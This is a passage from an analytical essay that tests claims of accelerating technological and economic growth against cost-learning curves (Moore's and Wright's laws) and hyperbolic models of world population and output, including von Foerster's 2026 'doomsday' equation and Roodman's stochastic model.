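He also wrote that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, when the features of transistors would be only a few atoms wide. Taken literally, this was wrong. Transistor counts have kept rising, and Robi Rahman of Epoch AI names them among the main causes of faster AI hardware in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. In 2024 Kurzweil still wrote of the physical limits of transistors as something to come. He was closer to the truth in expecting trouble, but it began fifteen years before his deadline, when Dennard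 scaling ended and shrinking transistors brought smaller benefits, even as their number kept rising. Moore's law was also never an example of accelerating growth. Gordon Moore first estimated a doubling every year, in 1965, and in 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years.

### Exponential or accelerating

The record of computing supports a weaker claim than premise 1. Since the 1940s, computing's price-performance has grown roughly exponentially, with a doubling time that has mostly stayed between one and four years. This growth lasted through several changes of technology, as Kurzweil said it would. It sped up markedly twice, when electronic machines arrived and again in the 1980s, so comparing 1900 with 2000 does show acceleration. But two jumps in a century don't show that the growth rate feeds on itself, and in the quarter-century since Kurzweil published his formula, the rate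 has been lower than it was when he wrote, according to both his own figures and his critics'.

The acceleration stopped even in computing, the most favourable case for the law, and other technologies make the premise look weaker still. Kurzweil included data storage among his examples, yet *To Store or To Regenerate?* reports that the price per terabyte of consumer hard drives fell by only about 9% a year between 2010 and 2022, which halves it roughly every seven years. Magnetic tape hardly became cheaper between its 2021 and 2025 generations.

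Growth could surge again. The growth rate rose in 1985 after two decades of decline, which few people would have predicted from the figures for 1980. If AI systems begin to design much better chips, the model in which computers create the knowledge could start to fit the data. That would be a change in how the technology develops, and the price record up to 2025 does not show it.

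## Moore's law and Wright's law: what makes technology cheaper

Premise 3 is that a feedback loop caused the acceleration in technology and the world economy. Falling prices can result from such a loop. A cheaper product sells more, and the extra sales bring in money and manufacturing experience that make it cheaper still. Prices can also fall for reasons unconnected with the product's own sales, such as a discovery in another industry. Moore's law and Wright's law both describe falling costs, but they imply different causes.

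### Two laws for one curve

Moore's law, in the loose sense that covers any technology, makes cost depend on the date alone:

y = B e^(−mt)

Here y is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, B is a constant that sets the starting cost, and m is the yearly rate of decline. The equation has no term for anything a firm or government does.

Wright's law goes back to Theodore Wright, who reported in 1936 that the cost of building a given model of airplane fell as a power of the number already built:

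y = B x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, the number of units made so far, which economists also call experience. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.32, cost falls by 20% per doubling. The usual explanation is learning by doing, in which workers and managers find better methods as they work.

If every factory closed tomorrow, Moore's law would have costs keep falling and Wright's law would have them stop. But factories rarely close all at once, and in 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out what happens when cumulative production grows exponentially, as x = A e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

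y = B A^(−w) e^(−wgt)

This is Moore's law with m = wg. The two laws then trace the same curve.

From 41 years of solar panel data, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated that g, the growth rate of cumulative production, was 0.318 a year and that w, the Wright's law exponent, was 0.380. Their product is 0.121, which matches the paper's estimate of m, the yearly rate of cost decline in Moore's law. At these rates, cumulative production grows 24-fold in ten years. Wright's law then predicts that the cost falls to 24^(−0.38) of its starting level, and Moore's law predicts e^(−1.21), both about 30%.

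The two laws' predictions differ only when the growth rate of production changes. If g fell by half, the cost after ten years would still be 30% of its starting level under Moore's law, but 55% under Wright's law. If factories made the same number of panels every year, each doubling of cumulative production would take about twice as long as the one before, so under Wright's law costs would fall more and more slowly.

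The match between m and wg is therefore weak evidence that production lowers costs. Suppose that university research alone made solar panels cheaper, and that the lower prices then attracted buyers. Costs would fall and production would grow, both smoothly, and a regression of one on the other would still return a w close to m/g. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that several different causes could have produced the same data. A smooth price trend, including the one for computing, has this problem no matter how long it lasts.

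### Which law forecasts better

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares how well each law would have forecast costs. The researchers collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with each series covering 10 to 39 years. They used a method called hindcasting, in which they fitted each law to only the data up to some past year, forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible starting year and target year.

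Wright's law predicted costs best, with Moore's law close behind. Typical forecasts from either law were off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty. A formula based on yearly rather than cumulative production did worse over short periods, which suggests that experience matters in addition to the savings from running a large factory. But Wright's law had an advantage because its forecasts used production figures for the target year, which a real forecaster would not have known.

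A sixth formula combined time and experience, so in principle it could have shown how much each contributed. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. We would expect a good fit and erratic forecasts if the data could not separate the two causes.

Data can rarely distinguish Moore's law from Wright's law, because adding up production over many years smooths out its ups and downs. In the data that Lafond, Bailey and colleagues used, the standard deviation of yearly growth was about 26 percentage points for aluminium production but only 4 for cumulative production. Cumulative production therefore grows at an almost steady rate, which makes its effect on cost hard to separate from the effect of time. Nagy and colleagues concluded that a proper test needs technologies whose production did not grow exponentially, and they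 had too few of them.

### Large differences between technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far anyone can trust such trends. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log yₜ = log yₜ₋₁ − m + nₜ

Each year the logarithm falls by m, the drift, and also moves by a random shock, n. Nothing pulls the cost back to an old trend line, so a bad year raises all later costs. If K is the typical size of a shock, a forecast τ years ahead from N years of data has an expected squared error of about

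K²(τ + τ²/N)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing m exactly. In over 6,000 hindcasts, errors grew with time roughly as the formula implies, but they were larger because shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction. After allowing for this correlation, Farmer and Lafond's forecast implied that solar modules would be about 80% cheaper in 2030 than in 2013, with a 5% chance that they would not become cheaper at all.

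If technologies generally improved faster and faster, costs would tend to be lower than forecasts that assumed a constant rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in either direction in such forecasts over periods of up to 11 years. Over longer periods, where they had less data, costs tended to be slightly higher than forecast.

The rates themselves differ enormously. The table converts some of their estimates into yearly percentages.

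| Technology | Yearly change in cost | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
| Transistors | −39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar modules | −10% | 7 years |
| Styrene (used in plastics) | −7% | 10 years |
| Milk (US) | −2% | 35 years |
| Crude oil | +1%, no clear trend | – |
| Nuclear electricity (US) | +14% | – |

Coal, nuclear power and solar power all produce electricity, and investors could put money into any of them, but their prices have followed different paths. The price of coal has fluctuated within a factor of about three for 150 years with no trend, and nuclear electricity became more expensive. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. If one general process made technology cheaper wherever people invested, these prices should have followed more similar paths.

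These samples probably make progress look more common than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including oil and nuclear power. A forecaster at the start of each series could not have known which ones to drop. The original 66 were not a fair sample either, because they were chosen by what data was available, and Lafond and colleagues note that much of the database comes from published experience curves. Researchers seldom publish a curve for a product that never became cheaper or that vanished after three years. People also remember Moore's law because it lasted, and have mostly forgotten those who made equally confident predictions about nuclear power. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of nuclear power's cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

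### Evidence from wartime production

A good test of whether production lowers costs would vary production for reasons unrelated to price and measure how costs change. The Second World War came close to such an experiment, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used it in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* to separate the effects of experience and time.

American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and battlefield needs determined what the military ordered. In March 1942 the War Production Board ranked its criteria for placing contracts, with speed of delivery first and price not on the list. Price probably still had some influence, for example when two similar aircraft could do the same job. But falling prices clearly did not cause the overall rise in demand, so any link between production and cost must have been mainly the effect of production on cost.

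Wartime output also rose and then fell, which made the effect of experience easier to separate from the effect of time. Ford began building its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September, but output had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour hours per car kept falling throughout. This fits Wright's law, in which cost depends on cumulative output rather than the current rate of output, though data from one model of car cannot rule out a simple time trend.

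The researchers therefore assembled three sets of data. The first has 152 monthly series of the labour needed per aircraft, ship or vehicle, including 23 from Ford's archives. The second has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, taken from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third has ten indices of contract prices, seven of which they used in the main analysis. For each set, they estimated how much costs fell with experience and how much with time alone.

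| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of decline from time | Share from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 14% | 33% | 67% |
| Unit costs | 4% | 60% | 40% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 54% | 46% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed about equally. The figure for labour probably overstates the role of experience in total cost, because factories also bought more machinery, which saves labour but costs money. The share of experience is a little under half in the other two rows, which are a better guide.

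Nobody recorded how much experience manufacturers had before the war, so the researchers had to estimate it. Under a wide range of assumptions, the share from time stayed below about 70%, with experience accounting for the rest. The contract-price result is fragile because the effect of experience disappeared when they let each category follow its own time trend, although the uncertainty was large. They also had no monthly data on research spending, which grew quickly during the war and could account for part of either share. American factories were mass-producing mostly fixed designs, so the figures may not apply to products that engineers redesign every year.

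Even so, this is the best evidence here that making more of something makes it cheaper. But it covers only half of the loop. The study could measure the effect of production on cost because wartime demand depended little on cost.

### The strength of the full loop

A model by Nordhaus, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer set out in the same paper, joins the two halves. Costs fall at rate m, partly through experience and partly through outside improvements at rate a. Demand grows at rate g, partly because the product gets cheaper and partly for outside reasons, such as rising incomes, at rate d:

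m = a + wg

g = ηm + d

The elasticity η (eta) is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. Solving the two equations gives

m = (a + wd) / (1 − wη)

The product wη measures the strength of the loop. If cumulative production grows by an extra 1%, cost falls by w%, and the lower cost raises demand by wη%. When wη is 0.5, the first push leads to a second half as large, a third a quarter as large, and so on, for a total of twice the first push. The loop then makes costs fall twice as fast, but at a constant rate. That rate also depends on the outside pushes, a and d. If both are zero and wη is below 1, the growth rate fades toward zero.

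The loop accelerates by itself only if wη is above 1, in which case growth is hyperbolic. This is because, with no outside pushes, Nordhaus's equations reduce to dx/dt = kx^(wη), the growth equation with a feedback exponent of wη − 1. With the solar estimate of w = 0.38, demand would have to rise by more than 2.6% for every 1% fall in price to meet this condition.

Steady trends imply that most technologies are below this threshold. When costs and production both follow steady exponentials, wη equals the share of the cost decline that comes from experience multiplied by the share of demand growth that comes from lower prices. Unless outside forces push costs up or demand down, neither share can exceed 1, so their product can't either. If experience explains half of the cost decline, as it roughly did in the war, and lower prices explain half of the growth in demand, the loop has a strength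 of 0.25 and makes costs fall a third faster than they otherwise would. A steady Moore's-law trend is therefore compatible with a loop, but it is evidence against one that accelerates on its own.

The model is a simple one that assumes a single product, constant elasticity and a price equal to cost. It also treats *a* as external, though some of those improvements might come from other industries growing through their own loops. Data on single products can't rule out a wider loop of that kind.

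### Batteries and solar panels

Electric-car batteries illustrate the whole loop. Their cost fell by more than 90% in about a decade, according to *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which models car buyers, car makers and battery suppliers. A later version of the paper estimates that cost fell by 9.2% for each doubling of experience, after allowing for general technical progress, factory size and the price of materials. A University of Chicago summary reports that, in the study's simulations, subsidies alone raised global sales of electric vehicles by 29.9%, while subsidies and learning together raised them by 170%. These sales figures depend on the model, but they show how subsidies can raise sales, which lowers battery costs and raises sales further.

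Learning by doing cannot explain most of the fall in battery costs, though. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 9.2%, a 90% decline would take about 24 doublings, a more than ten-million-fold increase in cumulative production. Much of the decline must have come from the other causes that the study separates out.

The recent decline in battery prices also shows no sign of accelerating. Average pack prices fell by 20% in 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). They fell by 8% in 2025, to $108 per kilowatt-hour, and the research firm BloombergNEF expected only a 3% fall in 2026, as EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) reported. Prices for stationary storage packs fell much faster than the average, by 45% in 2025, according to ESS News. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery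 Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes that year's overall decline to excess factory capacity, fierce competition and a switch to a cheaper chemistry. Excess capacity can lower prices for a while without reducing production costs.

Solar power has kept up its pace for much longer, helped by policies that created demand for it. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) splits the cost of solar and wind power into parts, using about 20,000 data points. The cost of solar modules and the other costs of building a solar farm have each fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become cheaper by only 4% a year, and the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. A likely reason is that turbines became cheaper per unit of power by getting bigger, which made them harder to install. Solar panels stayed about the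 same size. If these trends continue, solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while wind will cost $43 and approach a floor of about $35.

Wind capacity, like solar capacity, has grown roughly exponentially for decades, so the wind industry has had plenty of new experience to learn from. Wind and solar differ in how much each doubling of experience lowered costs, and for some parts of a wind farm it seems not to have lowered them at all. As turbines get cheaper, the parts that do not get cheaper make up more of the total cost, so the overall decline slows.

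Solar data may soon distinguish between the two laws, which earlier data could not. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that the two laws' forecasts will diverge once growth slows. The $8 forecast for 2050 assumes Moore's law, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15. They consider it an open question which law forecasts better.

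Premise 3 is therefore partly right about individual technologies. Lower costs raise demand, and the extra production lowers costs further, but this loop is strong for some products and weak or absent for others. Under Wright's law, costs fall at a rising percentage rate only if production grows at a rising percentage rate, and every product eventually runs short of new buyers. A loop that sped up for centuries would have to work through something broader than one product's market, such as population and the ideas people produce.

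## Hyperbolic models of world population and output

Premise 2 is that world population and output accelerated for millennia. Few people dispute the broad pattern for population. In the figures Kremer compiled for *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from then to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by 2% a year. No exponential fits this record, so researchers have looked for formulas in which the growth rate rises with the size of the population.

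### The doomsday equation

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the best-known of these formulas in *Science* in November 1960. Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, because its members compete for food and space, so its size follows an S-curve over time. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that people might be an exception. Because people can communicate, a larger population can form a more effective coalition against nature, and its growth rate may rise.

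That makes the feedback exponent positive. With N for the number of people and T for the date of the singularity, the growth equation has the solution

N = C / (T − t)^(1/ε)

where C is a constant. They fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and got

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The power of 0.99 corresponds to a feedback exponent ε of about 1.01. Because ε is so close to 1, the growth rate is roughly 1 divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half of those years. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the formula gives growth of 1.5% a year and a doubling time of 34 years. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

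The curve typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7%, which is close for data of this kind. It is unclear how they found the date without a modern computer. The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, thinks they probably settled on it somewhat informally and then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of population and of the time left until then. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same equation and the population figures of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

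Run backwards, the formula gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, not far from the 125,000 in Kremer's table. But it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper presents this as a bit of fun.

The exact day, Friday 13 November 2026, was also a joke. The stated error was plus or minus five and a half years, and even the figure 2026.87 only narrows the date to a range of about four days. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that von Foerster picked 13 November because it was his birthday.

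### How the forecast did

The table compares the formula with actual population. The actual figures up to 1990 are Kremer's.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |

For three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby reported this in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (*Science*, 1987), and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the same for 1994, about halfway to that date. According to the historian Alan MacEachern, population began to fall behind the formula around 1993.

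This record makes the formula look better than it was. Its central claim is that the growth rate keeps rising as population rises. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), and had fallen by half by 2020. In the 1960s population grew by 2.0% a year, faster than the formula's 1.6%. In the 1980s it grew by 1.8%, when the formula required 2.4%. The formula therefore stopped working within a decade of publication, but population had built up a lead over it by then, so comparing only population levels hid the failure for another 25 years.

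The world had about 8.3 billion people when the date arrived last month (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). The formula gives about two trillion for one month before that date. Commentators agreed that the formula had failed but disagreed about how it was meant.

Javier Birchenall published a reflection on von Foerster's "doomsday" paper in *Science* this year, called "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, writes that Birchenall acknowledges the paper's new way of modelling population, its early success and its eventual failure, but overlooks that it was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, and writes that von Foerster wanted to show that a stationary model of population was hopeless and to urge people to act before finite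 resources forced them to. TIME also reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's private papers and still could not say for certain whether he meant a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. The papers do show that the authors first wrote that humanity would "choke" to death, then changed this to "be squeezed".

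Rocha's account fits the paper, which describes only what will happen if population keeps growing as it had for two millennia. Cohen's criticism, that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children, is true of the formula but not of the paper, whose last part proposes a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold population steady. By its calculation, this would mean cutting the birth rate to about half. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), although nobody set such a target for the world, and population is still growing.

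### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

The coalition idea barely explains how more people lead to faster growth. Kremer supplied a mechanism, which is the clearest statement of the loop that premise 3 depends on.

He begins with how many people a given technology can support. Let A stand for technology and N for population, and treat the amount of land as fixed. Output is then

Y = A N^α

where α is less than 1, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is A N^(α−1), which falls as the population grows. Kremer then follows the economist Thomas Malthus in assuming that population rises when income per person is above a subsistence level, s, and falls when it is below. Population therefore settles where income equals s:

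N = (A/s)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, the power is 3, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people at the same income per person.

The other half of the loop runs from people to technology. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Ideas are also "nonrival", which means that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for anyone else. A plough costs the same to invent whether a thousand farmers copy it or a million. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. With g for the inventiveness of one person, the growth rate of technology is

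(dA/dt) / A = gN

Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, its growth rate is

(dN/dt) / N = [g/(1−α)] N

This is hyperbolic growth with a feedback exponent of exactly 1, almost the value von Foerster had found from the data alone.

An obvious objection is that ideas may get harder to find. Kremer allows for it with a more general equation proposed by the economist Charles Jones, in which A^φ measures how much existing technology helps or hinders further invention:

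dA/dt = gN A^φ

The simple model has φ = 1. For other values of φ, the feedback exponent of population is 1 − (1−α)(1−φ). If φ is zero, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. With α at two-thirds, the exponent is then two-thirds, and growth is still hyperbolic. The exponent stays positive as long as φ is above −2. In this model, ideas that are harder to find slow the loop but do not easily stop it, provided better technology keeps leading to more people.

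Kremer also considered a loop without people, in which technology speeds up its own growth, much as accelerationists describe. To reproduce the population record, φ would have to be about 4, so each doubling of technology would make technology grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up by anything close to that. Growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century and did not rise by that much again in the twentieth. Kremer concludes that φ is at most 1, so the historical acceleration must have come through the number of people. This is good evidence that technology did not accelerate its own growth in the past. It doesn't rule out machines one day doing the inventing, since the data come from a time when only people did.

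The mechanism alone doesn't guarantee a singularity, which also depends on the mathematical form of the links between population and technology. The demographer Ronald Lee had built a similar model in 1988, with population raising technology and technology supporting population. As Roodman explains, Lee wrote the links in a different form, and his solution is a double exponential, which never becomes infinite. Kremer's version restored the singularity at a finite date.

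### Testing the model on a million years

If the simple model is right, a chart of the population growth rate against population should show a straight line through zero. If technology improved at a steady rate regardless of population, the line would be flat. Kremer tested this with estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, which he divided into 37 periods.

He found that each additional billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of yearly growth (standard error 0.03). The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, and population explained 92% of the variation in growth rates. When he gave more weight to long periods, over which chance events average out, the slope barely changed, at 0.50, but population explained only 62% of the variation. Excluding data from before 200 BC also had little effect on the slope. Three other sets of population estimates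 gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82, and Europe, China and India each showed the same positive relationship.

Kremer also estimated the exponent from the data. The estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether he included the years after 1960, when growth had begun to slow. All are well above zero, though he warned that the data do not determine the value precisely.

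These regressions have the same weakness as the price trends in computing. Population and its growth rate both rose over time, so other things that rose over time could explain the result. Kremer reports that the calendar year is a poor substitute for population, but that an exponential function of the year can replace population for some choices of the constant. A growth rate that rises exponentially with time gives a double exponential, the curve in Kurzweil's law. The time series is therefore much stronger evidence for acceleration than for a hyperbola or a causal role for population. The early estimates are also rough, and a few sudden jumps could produce a similar slope.

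### Five regions that lost contact

Kremer's other test avoids part of this problem by comparing places instead of dates. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas flooded land bridges and almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and, in the model, should have advanced faster. All of them had roughly the same amount of time, so a trend that depends only on the date cannot explain differences between them.

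| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 |

Around 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. According to Kremer, Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island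 included.

Those odds hold only if every order was equally likely to begin with, which is doubtful. A bigger landmass tends to have more plant and animal species that people can domesticate, so land could matter for reasons other than the number of inventors. Five regions are also a very small sample.

The model also fits the size of the differences poorly. To reach the Old World's density by 1500, it needs a link between population and growth about six times as strong as in the time-series regressions. Even then it predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate. Kremer suggests that the figure for world population in 10,000 BC may be too low, and that counting sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World may distort the comparison. The ranking supports the idea that isolated populations advance more slowly when they are small, but gives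 much weaker support to the model's particular equation.

Unlike von Foerster's formula, Kremer's full model can account for the slowdown after 1968. Population takes time to respond to better technology. As technological progress speeds up, population can no longer keep pace, so income per person rises, and beyond some level of income people have fewer children. Population growth then stops accelerating because people are richer, without famine or crowding. Kremer wrote after the slowdown had begun, so his model explains it but did not predict it. Because the model allows for a slowdown, though, the failure of the 1960 forecast does not refute his account of earlier history.

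### From population to output

The techno-capital loop concerns output, and output kept growing quickly when population slowed. Andrey Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, fitted estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973 with a steeper curve:

G = C / (2005.56 − t)²

Here G is world output. The square appears because, in his model, each person's output above subsistence grows in proportion to population, so total output above subsistence grows in proportion to population squared. In terms of output, the feedback exponent is 0.5.

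The curve accounts for 99.86% of the variation in the data, but it becomes infinite on 23 July 2005. For the year 2000 it gives about $560 trillion in 1990 dollars, around fifteen times the actual figure. Korotayev knew this and presented the date as a second "doomsday" that von Foerster could have announced with the right data. He claims only that the model is valid up to the 1970s. Even so, the error shows that a curve can fit two thousand years of data almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to the next thirty.

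One objection to all these models is that they treat the world as one population long before people in Central Asia and Hawaii could have shared ideas. Korotayev replies that for millennia most people lived in a belt of connected societies across Eurasia and North Africa, where crops, livestock, the wheel and ironworking spread from one end to the other. Isolated places such as Tasmania held too few people to affect the world total. This answer seems fair for the last two or three thousand years, but it gets weaker further back.

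### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman's 2020 model is the most statistically careful of these. He built it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know whether economic growth might change dramatically this century. He used gross world product (GWP) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion, calculated as 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year, and ends at $73.6 trillion. He chose output over population because he considers it a better measure of the capacity to innovate.

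The earlier models describe a smooth curve and treat departures from it as errors. But history doesn't return to a curve after a shock. A plague that kills a third of a population also removes its future inventors, so it lowers growth for generations. Roodman therefore built chance into the growth equation. Written informally, with Y for GWP, it is

growth rate of Y = kY^ε + δ + random shock

The first term is the familiar feedback. The second, δ, is a constant that allows for steady decay, as when buildings wear out or people forget skills. Shocks arrive at every instant, and each changes the level of output from which later growth starts. Financial economists use the same kind of mathematics to price options on shares. It also works well with unevenly spaced data, which matters here because the first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine.

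Roodman estimates the feedback exponent at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That is close to Korotayev's 0.5 and far from zero.

Roodman also used the model to simulate alternative histories from 10,000 BCE. Depending on chance, output sometimes explodes before 3000 BCE and sometimes has not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such runs, so the real past looks like a typical outcome of the model. Roodman had hoped that chance would make the infinity avoidable, but when the model starts from 2019 output, the probability that GWP never explodes is only about 1 in 10^69. The median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way.

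That range shows only how precisely the data determine the median explosion year. It leaves out random historical events, which could bring the explosion earlier or later, and the possibility that the equation is wrong. As a rough check, an exponent of 0.55 and 28 years left imply growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but GWP had taken 19 years to double, which is about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the formula gives 50 years left, which moves the infinity from 2047 to about 2069. The earlier date depends on growth first returning to the long-run trend, and Roodman's tests show that growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

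### Why Roodman does not treat 2047 as a forecast

Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite, and he notes that the quick failure of the 1960 population forecast should make anyone humble about predicting the human future. Like Ord, he takes the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out. One possible omission is the time people take to adopt inventions, since the equation assumes that ideas spread instantly, in infinitely small steps. A process with finite steps can reach enormous numbers but never infinity.

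Roodman does conclude from the model that growth of this kind is unstable. When δ is negative, there is one level of output at which the feedback balances decay. If output rises slightly above that level, the feedback strengthens and pushes it higher still, and if output falls slightly below, the feedback weakens and output shrinks further. Even above that level, output cannot keep growing at a steady rate. Roodman argues that standard economic models avoid this instability by assuming that some input, usually technology, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model.

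Roodman thinks the historical record suggests that the world economy could depart sharply from its present path in either direction. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another growth explosion, but he also describes a version of the model in which growth exhausts natural resources and output collapses. He concludes that people should work to make the bad paths less likely. His conclusion is nearly the opposite of the accelerationist one, although he starts from some of the strongest evidence for a self-accelerating economy.

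The main evidence against his reading is that growth in the richest countries has been steady. Output per person in the United States has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with no sign of the instability that the model implies. Roodman replies that economists have no simple theory of why it has been so steady. Population growth is the most natural explanation, but in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income kept rising at much the same pace. He therefore can't rule out that two centuries of steady growth are a pause in a longer acceleration, or the start of a lasting slowdown. His model can't be used to tell which, because the feedback in its equation has the same strength in every century.

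## Whether the historical data show continuous acceleration

The world economy grows far faster today than it did in 10,000 BC. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that growth sped up over thousands of years, as it would have if one feedback loop had been running throughout. The alternative is that growth stayed slow for most of history and jumped once or twice. Both accounts are consistent with the surge of the last few centuries, so evidence to distinguish them must come mostly from before the Industrial Revolution, when the data are least reliable.

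### Where the figures come from

Most population figures for the ancient world go back to one book, the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Kremer relied on it for 10,000 BC to 1900, and Roodman uses it too. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates of past output are the standard ones, made some population estimates himself, but he filled gaps from the *Atlas* and drew heavily on it for the years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman notes that authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if the estimates were independent.

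McEvedy and Jones themselves joked that they had not often pulled their population figures out of the sky. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, argues that many of the figures are little more than guesses, and that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population from their view of the local economy. If so, using the figures to test a theory linking population to economic progress may only recover what McEvedy and Jones already believed. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

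The output figures add little independent evidence. The economist Brad De Long found that from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth was associated with about $1,165 more output per person. He used this relationship to estimate incomes back to one million BC, so his ancient incomes are calculated from population growth rates. Maddison later estimated that income per person fell slightly between AD 1 and 1000 and then rose strongly by 1500, whereas De Long's method gives a strong rise in the first period and a slight one in the second.

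Roodman dropped that method, but his own series also depends on population. He fills the gaps between Maddison's dates by letting income rise and fall with population. His series therefore shows income falling after the Black Death, even though survivors in Europe probably became richer.

### What one wrong number can do

Kremer puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population grew about 60% faster between AD 1 and 1500 than it had before AD 1, which looks like acceleration long before industrialization. The table shows how this comparison changes if the AD 1 figure is too high or too low by a factor of 1.5.

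| Population in AD 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Yearly growth, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
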